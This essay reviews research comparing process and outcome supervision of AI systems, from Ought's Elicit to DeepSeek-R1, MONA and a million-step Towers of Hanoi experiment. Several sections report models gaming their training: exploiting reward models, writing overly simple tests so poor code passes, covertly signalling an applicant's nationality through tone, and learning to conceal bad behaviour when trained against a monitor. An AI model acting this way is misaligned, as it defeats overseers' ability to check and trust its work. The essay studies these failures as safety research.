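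The argument gives much more reason to research process supervision than to expect that people would switch to it. Even if a switch is unlikely, nobody can make one without a working alternative to supervising outcomes.

### Elicit as a working example

Elicit was Ought's attempt to build that alternative. In April 2022, Ought said that to succeed, Elicit should greatly increase the amount of good reasoning in the world and show that a system built from understandable, supervised steps can scale. In August, Ought added that it hoped others would copy the approach out of self-interest, "not because it's safe". This is a better answer to Vendrov than the self-policing story, because it gives maintainers a reason to keep the design, though only while the process-based product is at least as good as its rivals.

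Ought illustrated the approach with the question "Was this a double-blind study?" The system could split this into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. For the participants, it could determine whether there was a placebo by finding the paragraphs that discuss placebos and checking whether a given paragraph states that there was one. A small model could do this last check and return a confidence level and the relevant phrases.

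Ought had first built Elicit for forecasters, but moved to literature reviews after finding that the bottleneck for many forecasts was the research behind them. It planned to expand to other research work and eventually to any task involving evidence, plans and decisions. About 10,000 people a month were using Elicit by August 2022, up from about 1,500 in April.

These numbers show demand, but they don't show that splitting up tasks made Elicit useful. Literature review is also an easier test than the argument needs, because anyone with the paper can check whether a study used a placebo, but nobody can check a thirty-year forecast today.

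One reader worried that Elicit would speed up research on AI capabilities more than research on safety. Ought replied that if Elicit were useful enough to matter for capabilities, it should also be very useful for safety, and would help move the field towards safer designs. That assumes both kinds of researchers benefit about equally. Ought conceded that it did not yet support safety research very well and said it was working on this.

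Building a product also challenged Ought's preference for small steps. Ought acknowledged that it might split up tasks where this didn't help, and that simply using larger models could be the best way to solve some product problems.

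## How the two kinds of supervision compare in trained models

Most experiments since 2022 have tested something narrower than the process-based systems that Stuhlmüller and Byun described. These experiments use step-level supervision, in which developers train a single model with feedback on each step of its written reasoning instead of splitting the work among networks with separate jobs. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first controlled comparison on a language task and cited Stuhlmüller and Byun's 2022 post. They cautioned that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside the network, whatever it writes down.

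### Where a step's score comes from

Feedback on individual steps can still be outcome supervision if it depends only on final answers. Suppose a model has written two lines of a solution. Developers can have it finish from there many times and count how often it gets the right answer, then do the same after it writes the third line. If the success rate rises from 30% to 60%, they give the third line a score of 0.3 without anyone judging whether it makes sense.

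*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that such scores favour the same behaviour as the outcome itself. Let J(π) be the expected outcome when a model chooses its steps by some rule π, and let μ be the rule it used to finish the solutions. The scores for π's steps add up, on average, to J(π) − J(μ). Since J(μ) is fixed, the rule with the highest total score also has the best expected outcome. If a misleading step raises the measured outcome, these scores will reward it too.

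### Right answers for wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues used grade-school word problems and a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. For outcome supervision, they showed the model five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, kept those with the right final answer, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. In some versions they added a reward model, either to choose among 96 attempts at each test problem or to provide a training signal.

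"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" measures final-answer error, which is how often the final answer is wrong, and trace error, which is how often a correct final answer rests on at least one wrong step. In one example, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but in an earlier step it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

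| Training | Choice among 96 attempts | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps, then final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
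| Human-written steps, then a step-level reward model | Reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the two methods had similar final-answer error, and outcome supervision needed only a few tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But a much larger share of outcome supervision's correct answers had faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues reported that this rate, called trace error, was 12.4% at best when they trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method.

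That comparison leaves out the fifth row of the table, a model that first imitated human-written steps and then trained on final answers. Its trace error was 3.7%, so training on outcomes did not ruin the reasoning of a model that had started from good examples. The trace errors are also noisy, because they come from 200 problems per model and raters often disagreed. The 12.4% trace error would be 2.1% if we counted only mistakes that both raters saw, and 22.8% if we counted mistakes that either saw.

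Reward models trained only on final answers also predicted fairly well whether individual steps were correct. Their predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels they had trained on only 77% of the time, probably because recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. Training with such a reward model, without the human-written solutions, reduced trace error to 5.5%. The researchers warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. If people instead rated a system on how satisfied they were, it could score well by manipulating them.

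### Step labels on harder mathematics

About six months later, step-level supervision also led to more correct final answers than outcome supervision. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, used models based on GPT-4 and a harder set of competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. If nine steps score 0.98 and one scores 0.2, the solution scores about 0.17.

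For each of 500 test problems, the reward model trained on solution steps chose one of up to 1,860 solutions, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. It beat both majority voting and a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from new science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

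The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this was not quite a fair comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, using the large step-level reward model in place of human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, with feedback on either the steps or the outcome. Step-level feedback worked better at every amount of data. The researchers thought Uesato's team had seen no such advantage in final answers because that team had far fewer step labels.

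Safer methods often perform worse, and researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues described their result as a "negative alignment tax" because the method they considered safer also performed better. In 2023, this was the best evidence that process supervision could be competitive. But they tested only how well reward models choose among finished solutions, and did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. The labellers also knew the correct final answer, as they had in the 2022 study, so neither experiment tested whether people can judge steps towards an answer that nobody knows.

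### DeepSeek trains on final answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained on outcomes without any human-written reasoning (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). A program checked the model's final answers in mathematics and ran its code against tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but no reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

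For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and training made the better ones more likely. A solution's advantage was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The same advantage applies to every step in a solution, so when a solution reaches the right answer, training reinforces its bad steps as much as its good ones.

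During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human contestants. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how.

DeepSeek had also tried step-level reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, the model in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. Guo and colleagues published no figures for this attempt and said it did not prove that the method cannot work. They also found that step-level reward models were good at ranking finished solutions. This fits Lightman's results, because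 a reward model can be accurate enough to choose among solutions but too easy to exploit in long training.

The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers several later methods for rewarding individual reasoning steps. One of them, rStar-Math, trains a model to tell more promising lines of reasoning from less promising ones without explicit labels for each step. This avoids the cost of human labels, but if "promising" means likely to reach the right answer, it is outcome supervision in Ought's sense.

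R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the later R1 model's reasoning more readable, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance. The reward made the language more consistent, but it did not produce reasoning that a person could check.

### How much information an outcome carries

One possible explanation for the success of step labels is that a final result carries too little information to learn from efficiently. If a solution has fifty steps and fails, the learner does not know which step to blame. The main theorem of Jia and colleagues limits how much this can matter. Suppose a learner sees n attempts of H steps each, with only the total reward for each attempt. It can estimate a reward for every step by finding the step rewards that best fit the totals. Its error in predicting how well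 some new way of choosing steps will perform is then at most on the order of

H^1.5 × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the data cover the new behaviour. If some step in some situation is ten times as frequent in the new behaviour as in the data, C is at least 10. With everything else fixed, doubling the number of steps requires up to eight times as many attempts. Outcome supervision may therefore need more data than process supervision, but the increase is at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

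The theorem assumes that C is not too large and that the true reward function is among those the learner considers. The first assumption is a problem for language models. If each token counts as a step, the situation includes all the text so far, so C is a comparison of entire texts. It can then grow exponentially with their length, which makes the guarantee very weak.

The theorem also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the true step rewards, which excludes the cases that worried Ought most. For example, if an AI adviser falsifies a company's accounts, the measured outcome looks good even though the steps were bad. More outcome data would not correct this.

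### Approval without results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a method closer to Ought's business adviser, whose decisions a supervisor approves in advance. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), rewards the system for each action, and the reward can include an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards for later actions also strengthen earlier ones. MONA removes this link, so the system gains nothing in training from an action that sets up a later trick.

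In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA used the same rewards for each step but did not let the reward for the code affect how the model learned to write tests. This led to a lower measured reward but better code. So rewarding each step was not enough by itself to stop the model from learning to write overly simple tests. The set-up was artificial, with only two steps, and the researchers had to tell the model to program badly at first so that training had something to improve.

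In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten application. In the invented data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. With MONA, it did not learn to do this. But the signalling returned when the researchers based approval of the rewritten application on whether a fixed copy of the model then made the correct decision. To prevent it, approval had to depend on whether the rewritten application looked good to the overseer.

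Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can make a system less capable, as Byrnes had argued, and that a system trained with it would struggle to learn something like AlphaGo's move 37. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend it for later ones whose results people can't evaluate reliably. MONA also doesn't prevent a single bad action that looks good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues warn that ordinary training against a monitor can teach a system to conceal bad behaviour, so grading a model's written reasoning may make that reasoning less faithful.

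### Splitting tasks among models

Ought returned to factored cognition with language models as the workers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023) describes how Ought's developers improved question-answering programs for Elicit. They began with a simple split of the task, compared the program's answers with correct ones, found the step that had failed and fixed it, often by splitting it further. A tool called ICE showed the input and output of every model call.

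At the time, Elicit answered a question about a paper by having one model rank the paragraphs and another answer from the top one. This method correctly identified whether a medical trial had used a placebo in 71% of 48 papers. All its errors came from missing a placebo that the trial had used. The developers then had the program check every paragraph for an answer and combine the results, which raised accuracy to 98%. Accuracy at describing the placebo rose from 25% to 65%, but this was measured on only 20 papers. Accuracy rose from 53% to 70% on whether participants had stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers.

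These gains were large, but they mostly came from helping the models use long texts. For the placebo question, the developers also had the program examine each group in the trial, as they would themselves, but this added almost nothing. A simple keyword search scored 94% on the same question, though it could rarely describe the placebo. The developers also had the correct answers throughout and did not compare their programs with a model trained on outcomes for the same tasks. Reppert and colleagues still considered process supervision ahead, because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush" process supervision on performance unless the infrastructure improved.

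*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) later split a task much further. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The experiment used 20 disks, for which the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system gave gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other, discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format because these often contained mistakes. It completed the puzzle without an error.

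Voting made the difference. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of completing s steps without an error is at least

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

If each step has a 0.999 probability of being correct, a system without voting would almost certainly fail over a million steps. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes raises the chance of completing the whole task correctly to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. The model's errors were much closer to independent than those of Ought's judges. In two runs on 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times, though one step in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting.

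This is good evidence that long chains of small steps need not fail. But the researchers supplied the strategy, and a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. The experiment therefore didn't test whether models can find the right approach, the part of factored cognition that Stuhlmüller had found hardest to explain. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between insight and execution, and say they tested only execution. They report promising early results with models that also choose how to split a task, but the task was multiplying large numbers, which also has a well-known method. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split up this way.

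### Where results are scarce

Ought feared that AI would improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to measure. DeepSeek's experience partly supports this. For writing and other tasks without a reliable check, Guo and colleagues relied on human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, because longer training taught the model to exploit the reward model. They called such tasks an open challenge for their method. They were surprised that R1 also did better than DeepSeek's earlier V3 model on humanities and social science questions, but those were exam questions with known answers.

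METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has grown rapidly, but mainly on software tasks whose results a program can check. The trend also doesn't show which form of supervision produced the progress, because METR compares finished models rather than training methods.

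Forecasting is closer to Ought's original concern. The website Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI systems with professional forecasters. But the questions usually resolve within months, so developers can check the forecasts and improve their systems. The tournaments do not test forecasts over several decades, where Ought most wanted an alternative to waiting for results.
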